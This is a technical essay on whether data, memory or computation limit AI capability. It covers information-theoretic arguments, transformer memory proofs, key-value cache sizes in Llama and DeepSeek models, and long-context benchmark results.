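The rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes to write down, and the algorithm that trains networks to play it is also short. Yet the trained networks contain tens of millions of learned values. In Shannon's terms, these values hold hardly any information, because they follow from a short program and some random numbers. Finzi and colleagues argue that the information came from the computation, which took thousands of hours on Google's TPUs.

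They also point out that a player with unlimited computing power would need none of this knowledge, because it could play perfectly using minimax, a short program that follows every line of play to the end of the game. Bremermann's limit rules out such a search for chess, so a real player needs to know about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. On this view, AlphaZero's knowledge makes up for the computing it cannot do during a game.

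The explanation is plausible, but Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The tens of millions of values don't measure it either, since Finzi and colleagues say that the size of a stored network can greatly exceed the information in it. The case against Holloway doesn't depend on the exact amount, because AlphaZero improved from random to superhuman play without any outside data beyond the rules.

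AlphaZero had an advantage that many systems lack, because the rules of a game amount to a perfect simulator. The machine can play as many games as it has time for, and the rules determine who won each one. Something similar is possible in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code. A system cannot learn facts this way if it can neither compute nor observe them, so AlphaZero could not find out who won the 1972 world chess championship by playing against itself.

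The method also takes a lot of computing. In the comments on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, one reader offered AlphaZero as a counterexample to the claim that learning must be slow, since it quickly rediscovered centuries of chess theory. The essay's author replied that playing millions of games is a lot of processing. AlphaZero shows that computing can replace data in some fields, which makes computing more important as a possible limit.

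### Control and the law of requisite variety

A better argument for a limit on input comes from control theory. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A controller, such as a thermostat or a pilot, has to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. Under Ashby's law, it cannot counter more distinct disturbances than it can tell apart and respond to.

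Let D be the disturbance, R the controller's response and O the outcome, and suppose that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance. It follows that H(D) is at most H(R) + H(O), or

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

To hold the outcome perfectly steady, so that H(O) is zero, the responses need at least as much entropy as the disturbances.

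The data processing inequality extends this to the controller's sensors. If the controller chooses its response R from the sensor reading S alone, then D → S → R is a chain like the one above. The response cannot contain more information about the disturbance D than the sensor reading does, so H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;S). Better reasoning cannot reduce the uncertainty in the outcome, H(O), below this level.

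Suppose a robot has to turn machine parts upright. Each part arrives pointing in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart and all equally likely, so the disturbance has an entropy of 3 bits. With a camera that recognises all eight directions, the robot can choose the right turn every time. With a sensor that shows only which half of the circle the part points to, it gets 1 bit. That narrows the possible directions from eight to four and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so only one part in four ends up upright, however clever the robot is.

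Here, unlike in Holloway's argument, only more input can help, and the sensor is a binding limit in the strict sense. How often this happens depends on the task. Many disturbances can share one response, as when a driver brakes the same way for a dog and a ball. Some need no response because the system absorbs them, as a thick wall absorbs changes in outside temperature. If one disturbance helps predict the next, a controller that has learned the pattern needs less fresh information each time. In the example, if the parts always arrived in the same sequence, the controller would soon need no camera.

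Ashby's law also sets a limit for each task separately. A robot with a poor camera may still play excellent chess, and its sight would improve with a better camera but not necessarily with a faster processor. The law is no reason to think that AI in general is close to a limit.

### How much a learner can infer from little data

If data sets only an upper limit on what a machine can learn, it matters how high that limit is and how quickly a machine could approach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that the limit is extremely high. In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice stars changing in brightness, one per second, in what looks like a binary code. After a month and a half they have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which form a picture. Scientists study it for ten years and develop two main theories.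 The start of a second picture rules out one theory, and a third picture forces a major revision of the other. By the fifth, they can predict roughly what they will see and have worked out much of the physics of another universe.

Yudkowsky then goes further and claims that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly from evidence, watching webcam video of a falling apple, would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and redundant or irrelevant bits eliminate less. But with repeated halving, twenty well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in a million, and the aliens' first picture contains four million bits. He objects when people hear that a quantity has a limit and assume that the limit must be close to what humans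 can do.

The story is fiction, so it illustrates Yudkowsky's view without testing it. The webcam frames also could not favour general relativity over Newton's theory, because for an apple falling near the Earth's surface the two differ by only about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. But then the hypothesis comes mostly from the machine's ability to generate and compare theories, which takes computing power. His ideal reasoner, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, would need infinite computing power.

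*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, whose pseudonymous author has worked in AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, distinguishes what the data imply from what a learner can work out in a given time. It argues that a learner has to build each new inference on earlier ones, as children learn to multiply before they learn about powers. A system that skips steps must already have the knowledge they would have provided, either from earlier training or from its designers. The author concludes that a system starting from nothing will always need a lot of data and time. A superintelligence is still possible on this view, because it can store and reuse what it has learned.

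The essay gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The map contains all the information needed, but the essay says computers could not solve the problem for a couple of hundred cities within the lifetime of the universe. This is true of trying every route, but not of the best methods. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Another LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, objects more generally that the theory of hard problems has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because it deals mainly with exact, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. The essay's author admits that the comparison is loose, and that the number of steps needed to discover gravity might grow only in proportion to the data.

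The step-by-step argument is more convincing, but it leaves open how much starting knowledge a fast learner needs. One reader pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which would tightly limit what people know at birth. The author replied that turning DNA into a person also requires the machinery of living cells, but later agreed that the DNA and machinery together could probably be compressed into something very small. If so, a little of the right built-in knowledge might let a machine learn as quickly as a child, although nobody yet knows how to write it.

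Yudkowsky's position and the essay's conflict less than they seem to. He is mainly describing the limit that the data sets on what a machine can learn, and the essay is about how fast a real machine can approach that limit. But the essay never defines "slow", and its author concedes that there may be no rigorous definition. Without one, the argument can show that no machine will become superintelligent instantly, but not whether the process would take an afternoon or a century.

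## How much input a given memory can hold

A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states. Suppose a machine reads an input of n bits once, keeps only what fits in that memory, and then has to write the input out exactly. If n is larger than b, the 2^n possible inputs outnumber the states, so at least two inputs leave the memory in the same state. The machine then gives the same output for both, so at least one output is wrong.

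The number of memory states also limits how often the machine can succeed. Each state leads to one output, so the machine can reproduce at most 2^b of the 2^n inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, its chance of success is at most 2^b/2^n, which halves with each missing bit of memory. A machine whose memory is ten bits too small succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, and neither a better algorithm nor a faster processor can raise that limit.

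The argument assumes that the machine sees the input only once, that any input is possible, and that the copy must be perfect. Real tasks are usually easier. Ordinary text has patterns that let a program compress it, and a program can answer a question about a contract's notice period without keeping an exact copy of the contract.

The minimum is also small by modern standards. Each token from a typical vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to identify, so a million tokens of arbitrary text fit into about 2.1 megabytes. A cheap phone has a thousand times as much memory. Language models run short of memory on long inputs because they store far more than the text.

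### Copying with a fixed memory

Some language models do have a fixed-size memory. State space models such as Mamba keep a summary of what they have read and update it after each token, so a long input takes up no more memory than a short one. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) applies the counting argument to every model of this kind. If a model has S possible states and has to copy a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, it fails with probability above 1 − S/D^L, so it fails more than half the time if its memory is smaller than L log₂ D − 1 bits. The theorem holds regardless of how many parameters the model has or how long it spends on each update.

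Transformers avoid this limit because their key-value cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and writing the token that follows them there. It can make a mistake only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D, the probability that any run of n tokens repeats is below L²/D^n. For 1,000 random letters and runs of eight, that is less than one in 200,000. The cache still grows roughly in proportion to the string's length, which is close to the minimum that the counting argument allows. Their theorem shows that such a transformer exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

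They therefore also trained models to copy random letters. The transformers and the Mamba models had about 160 million learned values each. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. When trained on strings of at most 50 letters, the transformers became gradually less accurate on longer strings, while the fixed-memory models' accuracy dropped to zero almost at once. In another test, models already trained on ordinary text had to find a number in a phone book given in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

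A shortage of memory does not explain the copying results. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each, and Mamba's state is far larger. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model may have room for its input and still not learn to store it. Their theorem becomes relevant for much longer inputs, and their experiments mostly measured how easily each design learns to use its memory.

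### The memory that attention needs

In attention, each earlier token has a key and a value, each a list of d numbers, and the new token has a query. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key to measure how well they match, turns the results into weights that grow exponentially with the match, and adds up the values with those weights. The key-value cache stores the keys and values.

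Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, asked whether a cleverer program could produce the same results from a much smaller record. They proved that, for n arbitrary tokens, it needs memory of at least the order of n × d bits. The proof turns the program into a way of sending a message:

1. Alice has a table of n rows and d columns, filled with zeros and ones. Bob wants to know one entry, but Alice does not know which. If only Alice can send a message, it has to contain on the order of n × d bits, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time.
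2. Alice feeds her table to the attention program. Each row becomes the value of one token, and the keys are vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. She then sends Bob the contents of the program's memory.
3. Bob enters a query that points in the direction of one key. Because the weights grow exponentially with the match, almost all the weight falls on that token. The program's output is then close to the row Bob wants, and he can read off the entry.
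4. The memory contents have done the work of Alice's message, so they must be at least as long.

The result still holds if the program only has to get within a fixed percentage of the right output. The result requires d to be at least on the order of log n, because a space with fewer dimensions can't fit n nearly perpendicular keys. Haris and Onak also proved that having each token draw on only a few others doesn't reduce the memory needed, unless those few follow a known pattern. For example, a model that uses only the last thousand tokens doesn't need to store earlier ones.

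The theorem describes how memory grows but doesn't give a useful figure in gigabytes. With the constants in the proof, a million tokens would require vectors of about 18,000 numbers, whereas 128 is a common size. A tighter construction would need much shorter vectors.

A more important assumption is that the values can be anything. In a language model, the keys and values follow from the text and the model's fixed weights, so a program that kept only the text, at 17 bits per token, could recompute them all. The cache saves that work. Haris and Onak conclude that compression has to exploit structure in the data. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) later showed when this is possible. Once attention can pick out individual tokens precisely, no compression method beats random sampling in every case unless it uses information about future queries,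 however repetitive the cache is. The problem is like having to shorten a phone book before knowing which name someone will look up.

### Combining two facts in one step

A model that holds the whole input may still be unable to combine its parts. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n women, and ends with the question. An attention layer usually runs several comparisons in parallel, called heads. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number cannot answer all such questions correctly if

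H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof again uses people who exchange messages. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question concerns Helen, so her message has to cover everyone, which takes n log₂ n bits if any combination of professions is possible. In an attention layer, everything that the list of professions contributes to the answer passes through one weighted sum and one total weight per head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. If this is less than n log₂ n, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about at least one of them.

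Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion learned values, has 128 heads of 128 numbers in each layer. At 16 bits per number, one layer can pass on 264,192 bits, which is too few for lists of more than about 18,600 people. With 100,000 people and random lists, one such layer would give a wrong answer at least 28% of the time.

Peng and colleagues say, however, that their result does not hold for models with more than one layer, and Llama has 126. After one layer has found Helen, the next can look up her profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument by treating each layer as a round of messages, and proves that chains of L such steps are hard for a model with L layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for single-layer state space models.

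A model can also write down that John's mother is Helen and continue from there. Peng and colleagues proved that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows with the lists, at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). With the constant in their proof and a layer like Llama's, this minimum stays below one step until n is about 2.6 billion. The theorems explain why a transformer needs depth or intermediate notes, but they do not come close to limiting what a model the size of Llama can do with a million tokens.

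### The key-value cache in gigabytes

Ordinary arithmetic gives a much tighter limit than any of these proofs. Every layer of a transformer stores its own keys and values, so the cache for each token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value stored for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. It therefore uses 516,096 bytes per token, about 240,000 times the 17 bits needed to identify the token.

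Llama's context window is 131,072 tokens, and a full window needs a 68-gigabyte cache. A hypothetical input of a million tokens would need a 516-gigabyte cache, enough to fill about 6.5 of NVIDIA's H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model's weights, also at 2 bytes each, take another 810 gigabytes, so one user with a million tokens would occupy 17 H100s. Each further user with an input that long would need about 6.5 more, because users can share the weights but each needs a separate cache unless their inputs begin with the same text.

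The cache also limits speed, because the model has to read all of it for every token it writes. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second. If seven H100s split the cache equally, each reads 74 gigabytes per token, which takes 22 milliseconds. The model can then write at most 45 tokens per second, not counting the time it takes to read the weights.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this step, so faster arithmetic would not help. In Llama, each two-byte cached number is used in 16 multiplications and 16 additions, or 16 FLOP per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle about 95% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed.

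### The arithmetic of reading the input

The model has to read the whole input before it can write anything. While reading, it processes many input tokens at once and uses each weight for all of them, so it spends less time waiting for memory than it does when writing.

Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. For a million tokens, that makes 2 × 405 billion × 1 million, or about 0.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Attention adds work for every pair of tokens, and an input of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs. For each pair, every layer performs 4 × 16,384 FLOP: a multiplication and an addition to compare the query with the key, and the same again to add up the values, for each of the 16,384 numbers in its 128 heads. Over 126 layers, the total is

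2 × 126 × 16,384 × n²,

or 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP for a million tokens.

The linear and quadratic parts of the arithmetic are equal at about 196,000 tokens. Below that length, the total is roughly proportional to the length of the input, and well above it, doubling the input quadruples the total. Reading a million tokens, 7.6 times Llama's actual window, takes 28 times as much arithmetic as reading a full window. The 17 accelerators that hold the model and the cache could do it in about five minutes at their peak rate, or twelve at 40% utilisation.

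Ten million tokens would need ten times the cache of one million, but about 85 times the arithmetic. For a model built like Llama, the time needed to read very long inputs therefore grows faster than the memory needed to hold them. Developers can shorten that time by paying for more accelerators, as long as they can divide the work efficiently.

### How newer designs shrink the cache

Llama already saves memory by having each of its 8 key-value heads serve 16 query heads. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would be 16 times larger, and a million tokens would need 8.3 terabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on two models of that name, describes 8 key-value heads of size 128 as a common configuration and uses it as a baseline.

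DeepSeek V4 goes further by merging tokens. About half of its layers combine every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and the others combine every 128. Each entry is a weighted sum, and the model learns during training how to set the weights. Merging loses some detail, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes, so every layer also keeps an exact record of the last 128 tokens, which are usually the most relevant. This record stays the same size however long the input is. Each entry also serves as both key and value, which removes the factor of 2 from the formula.

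Storing numbers less precisely saves more space. DeepSeek V4 keeps most of its cache in 8-bit numbers, and V4.1-Flash, a later model, uses 4-bit numbers for its long-range cache. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), this reduces accuracy very little because the later stages of training use rounded numbers.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads for each token, but not how much it stores. In the layers that merge every 4 tokens into one entry, a fast scoring step called an indexer rates all the entries for each new token, and attention then uses only those with the highest scores. The larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of the 250,000 entries that a million tokens produce. The cache has to keep the rest because the indexer may select any of them for a later token.

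Haris and Onak proved that a program that selects what to read in advance needs time proportional to n × d for the last token. Their proof does not cover an indexer, which selects what to read after it receives the query. DeepSeek's indexer still has to check every entry briefly, so its work grows with the input. V4.1-Flash limits this growth: one layer selects up to 16,384 candidates, and later layers search only those. DeepSeek calculates that generating a token after a million others takes a quarter more arithmetic than generating one after 4,000, if 4-bit and 8-bit operations count for less than 16-bit ones.

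Operators can also move the cache to cheaper memory. DeepSeek keeps caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so users can resume a conversation or ask a second question about the same document without the model reading everything again. Drives work better for storing caches than for active use. At 7 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for a fast drive, loading Llama's million-token cache would take 74 seconds. That is much faster than twelve minutes of reading, but far too slow to repeat for every token.

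### A million tokens in DeepSeek's models

V4-Pro has 61 layers, of which 30 merge 4 tokens at a time and 31 merge 128. An entry consists of 512 numbers. The layers that merge 4 tokens also store 128 numbers per entry for the indexer. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for each token takes up

- 640 × 2/4 = 320 bytes in each of the 30 layers, or 9,600 bytes
- 512 × 2/128 = 8 bytes in each of the 31 layers, or 248 bytes.

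The total is 9,848 bytes, about a fiftieth of Llama's figure. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, also calculated this total. They estimate that a model of the same depth built like DeepSeek's previous version, V3.2, would need 8.7 times as much memory. In practice, V4-Pro stores most of these numbers in one byte or less, which halves its cache again.

In V4.1-Flash, only 4 of the 40 layers create a long-range cache, and most of the others reuse it. Three of the four merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, with 288 for its 512 numbers and their scaling factors and 68 for the indexer. The cache therefore takes 890 bytes per token, the figure that DeepSeek reports.

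| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for a million tokens (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2 bytes per number | 516,096 | 516 |
| Design of DeepSeek V3.2 with 61 layers, 2 bytes per number | about 85,900 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2 bytes per number | 9,848 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, mixed precision | about 4,900 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, mostly 4-bit numbers | 890 | 0.9 |

Between Llama in 2024 and V4.1-Flash in 2026, the memory needed for a long input fell by a factor of 580, almost entirely because of changes in model design. The H100's memory has not changed since 2024. With caches this small, the model takes up much more memory than one user's input. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion learned values, which would fill 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, about 160 times the size of its million-token cache.

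The smaller caches are consistent with the memory theorems, which concern exact or nearly exact attention over arbitrary values. DeepSeek's models compute something different from standard attention, and they learn what to keep during training. Because people tend to ask similar kinds of questions about similar texts, this training may provide some of the information about future queries that Haverbeck and colleagues say good compression needs.

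It is harder to tell how much the compression reduces capability. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash uses a quarter of the cache of V4-Flash, the smaller of the V4 models, and performs better. But V4.1-Flash is also nearly twice as large and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cache. A large context window also does not guarantee that a model uses everything in it, so that has to be tested by experiment.

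Memory also remains a limit. DeepSeek still lists cache storage and data transfer among the main obstacles to making its models cheaper to run. An operator with thousands of users needs thousands of caches, so memory can limit how many people a machine serves even when it no longer limits the length of one person's input.

### Reading the input again

The counting argument applies to a machine that reads its input only once. A machine that can reread its input from a disk can copy a million tokens with only a 20-bit counter to track its position and enough memory for one token.

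Transformers could use the same trick. Peng and colleagues point out that a transformer needs only on the order of log N bits of working memory for an input of N tokens if it recomputes each intermediate result whenever it needs it. But the running time then grows exponentially with the number of layers, which rules this out for a model with 126 layers.

A less extreme version would process the whole text one layer at a time and discard each layer's keys and values afterwards. For Llama and a million tokens, this would need about 37 gigabytes instead of 516. However, the model would have to repeat the 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP of reading for every token it writes, so each token would take twelve minutes on the same 17 accelerators.

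DeepSeek recomputes data where this takes little processing. V4.1-Flash deletes its exact record of recent tokens after a few minutes and rebuilds it if the user returns. Rebuilding it exactly would mean rereading 128 tokens for each of the 40 layers, or 5,120 in total. The system rereads only 128, which gives a slightly different result. DeepSeek says the difference has a negligible effect on answer quality.

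A second reading can also be selective. A machine with very little memory can find the profession of John's mother by reading the prompt once to find her name, Helen, and again to find Helen's profession. Similarly, a fixed-memory model that is given a name before it reads a phone book only has to remember one number. If the name comes after the book, the model has to store the whole book or read it again.

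Some tasks require reading the input many times. Suppose two lists each record yes or no for the same million people, and a machine must find out whether anyone has a yes on both. Peng and colleagues cite a classical result that two people who each hold one of the lists must exchange a million bits to be sure of the answer. A machine that reads first one list and then the other can carry over only what fits in its memory each time it switches. With 1,000 bits of memory, it needs about 500 passes through both lists. If it can jump back and forth between them, it can compare the entries for one person at a time and finish in a single run with a 20-bit counter.

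External storage gives a machine this ability to jump. A one-terabyte drive holds about 470 billion tokens at 17 bits each, and a language model can use a search program to bring the relevant passages into its context window. The counting argument still applies to the computer and drive together, but at that size it hardly matters. The difficulty is choosing what to fetch. Search works well if a question includes the name of its subject, as a question about Helen does. It works less well for checking whether any two clauses in ten thousand contracts contradict each other, because the question's wording doesn't show which clauses to fetch, and the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of clauses.

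## Experiments that give models longer input

A language model can fail on a long input because the hardware can't hold all of it or because the model uses it badly. More memory would directly help only in the first case. If accuracy falls as inputs get longer but still fit within the context window, the immediate cause must be something other than a lack of room.

The usual experiment keeps the task fixed and adds text. For example, a model answers a question about one sentence, first with 1,000 tokens of unrelated text around the sentence and then with 100,000. Any consistent fall in accuracy comes from the added text. The *effective context length* is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated standard on a task, such as 80% correct answers. *Needle Threading* (2024), an early study that measured it, found that most models' effective lengths were far below their advertised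 limits.

### Why finding one planted sentence is too easy

In the best-known test, "needle in a haystack", the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Many models score almost perfectly, but the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 test, prevents this. For example, the tester might ask which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

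According to tianpan.co's *The Right-Edge Accuracy Drop* (2026), a summary of older tests, 11 of the 13 models in *NoLiMa* scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short inputs. Developers claimed windows of at least 128,000 tokens for all 13. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) objects that 72.4% of *NoLiMa*'s questions also require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. But a model needs the same knowledge at every length, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the fall.

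### Chroma's tests with fixed tasks

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sells retrieval tools, which select relevant passages to shorten a model's input, so it benefits commercially if models prove unreliable on long inputs. However, it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

For the main experiment, Chroma wrote eight sentences for each question, some close to the question's wording and others vaguer. It hid them at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. On short inputs, the better models found even the vague sentences. Accuracy fell as the texts grew, and it fell faster for the vaguer sentences. A sentence's position made no notable difference.

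Chroma also varied the surrounding text. In one test, it added sentences that resembled the answer, such as writing advice from a professor when the question concerned advice from a classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. In another test, it shuffled the surrounding sentences, and all 18 models did better than with the original order. Neither change added much text, so differences in memory use can't explain these results.

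A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while shortened versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did significantly better on the short versions. Letting models reason before they answered improved results on both versions but did not eliminate the difference. Some of the difference came from overly cautious answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates needed to answer, although the dates were there.

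Every model Chroma tested became less accurate even at copying text as the text got longer. Chroma gave the models up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them, and asked for an exact copy. Gemini models began to insert unrelated text at around 500 to 750 words, and one 5,000-word attempt by Qwen3-8B turned into a passage about taking a break and perhaps going to the beach. Ten thousand repetitions of "apple" fill only around 1% of GPT-4.1's million-token window. But this test is less controlled than the others, because a longer input also requires a longer output, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

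Chroma's results are strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 used long inputs badly, but they don't show whether accuracy falls because of the transformer design, training, or both.

### Tasks that grow with the input

In *Context Is What You Need*, Paulsen (2025) reported much more severe failures. He defined a model's maximum effective context window as the longest input it can take, for a given type of problem, before its performance measurably declines. Some leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens, and most had lost a lot of accuracy by 1,000. The effective windows were as much as 99% shorter than the advertised ones.

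The inputs were lists of statements such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons." Paulsen asked 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, four types of question:

- how many objects one person has
- how many objects there are of one colour or kind
- how many objects there are in total
- which people have objects of one colour or kind, sorted by name, with their numbers joined into one long string.

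He collected more than 66,000 answers. The models' rankings changed with the question. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up objects of one colour or kind, but among the worst at finding one person's number.

Only the first question stays equally hard as the list grows. A list of 1,000 tokens has roughly a hundred statements, so the third question requires adding up about a hundred numbers without a mistake. Paulsen averaged the results for the first question over ranges of 5,000 tokens, so the failures at 100 and 1,000 tokens must come from the other three. These failures show that models make mistakes in long chains of simple operations, which is a practical problem, but they do not isolate the effect of input length. A short computer program could answer all four questions with hardly any memory.

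In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) argue that an effective window can only be defined for a specific task. Finding one sentence takes about the same reasoning however long the text is. The work of adding up every entry grows in proportion to the text's length, and the work of comparing every pair of entries grows with the square of the length. In their tests, GPT-5's accuracy started to fall at shorter lengths on the tasks whose work grew faster.

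Hardware may still contribute indirectly. Paulsen cites earlier research in which models started to lose accuracy at half the length of their training texts, and another study in which extra training on long inputs improved retrieval by 10.5%. Attention requires more computation per token when training texts are long, so a developer short of computing power might train mostly on short texts and produce a model that uses its context window badly. Training compute would then be the limit, and adding memory to the machines that run the finished model would not help.

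### The lengths at which models keep 80% accuracy

Epoch AI compared many models on two long-input benchmarks and estimated the longest input at which each still reaches 80% accuracy. The data run to June 2025.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,500 |
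| Claude Opus 4 with extra thinking | 200,000 | 10,600 |
| o3 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 1,000,000 | 25,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

The size of a model's window is a poor predictor of how well the model uses it. Llama 4 Scout's window was 50 times as large as that of OpenAI's o3, but its 80% length was about 1/270 as long. The 80% length can also change a lot while the window stays the same. Extra thinking quadrupled it for Claude Opus 4, and it grew 34-fold between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released a month apart. The best 80% length rose more than 250-fold in nine months, far faster than hardware improves.

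The individual figures are much less reliable than the general pattern. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same version date, 25 March, but one has an 80% length of about 122,500 tokens and the other about 13,600. If accuracy declines slowly with length, a difference of a few percentage points can greatly change the length at which it crosses 80%. Some lengths, such as 30 tokens for Gemma 3 12B, are implausibly short for a long-input benchmark and probably come from extending a fitted curve.

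The threshold also mixes two abilities, answering the questions and handling long input. A model that answers the questions poorly may score below 80% at every length, even if added text doesn't affect its accuracy. Llama 4 Scout's result therefore means that its accuracy on these benchmarks was below 80% at almost any useful length, not that it could read only 460 tokens.

### Models released in 2026

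The best models have since become much better at finding things in long inputs. In OpenAI's MRCR benchmark, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the sixth. The version with eight such requests is much harder than finding one unusual sentence. At lengths between about 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by CodingFleet. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for Astra. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%.

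The developer produced these results itself, on its own benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long inputs, though he had not yet tried the model. OpenAI has since introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other tests from 2026 show that models still fail on harder tasks, often at lengths far below the limit. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made its synthetic tasks harder while keeping them at about 128,000 tokens, so the memory needed to hold the input stayed the same. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed on the harder ones.

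*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over real networks of connected items and increased the input from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but there were too few questions to rule out chance. Luna got more than half the answers wrong even at the shortest length, so its errors seem to come mostly from the difficulty of the task.

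Longer input still lowers scores in some tests. *LEAPS* (2026) put the scores of 30 models on a common scale for inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one category of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 2.04 standard deviations above the average to 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, which accepts a million tokens, became less accurate as its inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It was least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input, a pattern Chroma had not seen in its own needle test.

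In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models had to draw conclusions through a chain of logical steps. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps, but its accuracy declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between 14 and 16 steps and was close to chance at 22. Adding steps also made the inputs longer, but they stayed well within the models' context windows.

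Asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers without changing the input. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on long online discussions, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 60.0 to 66.7. GPT-5 gained only 2.4 points and an older Claude model did not improve, so more reasoning does not always fix poor use of the input.

### Working through more than the window holds

When an input is too long for the context window, one alternative to search is compaction, which means summarising the text whenever the window fills up. Each summary loses details that may matter later.

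Zhang and colleagues developed a method that lets a model write programs to handle its own input. It works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a Python programming session. The model sees only a short description, such as the input's length and first few words.
2. The model writes code that searches the input or splits it into pieces.
3. The code can send pieces to another copy of the model, or to a smaller one, and store the replies. A loop can make thousands of these calls without the main model having to write each one out.
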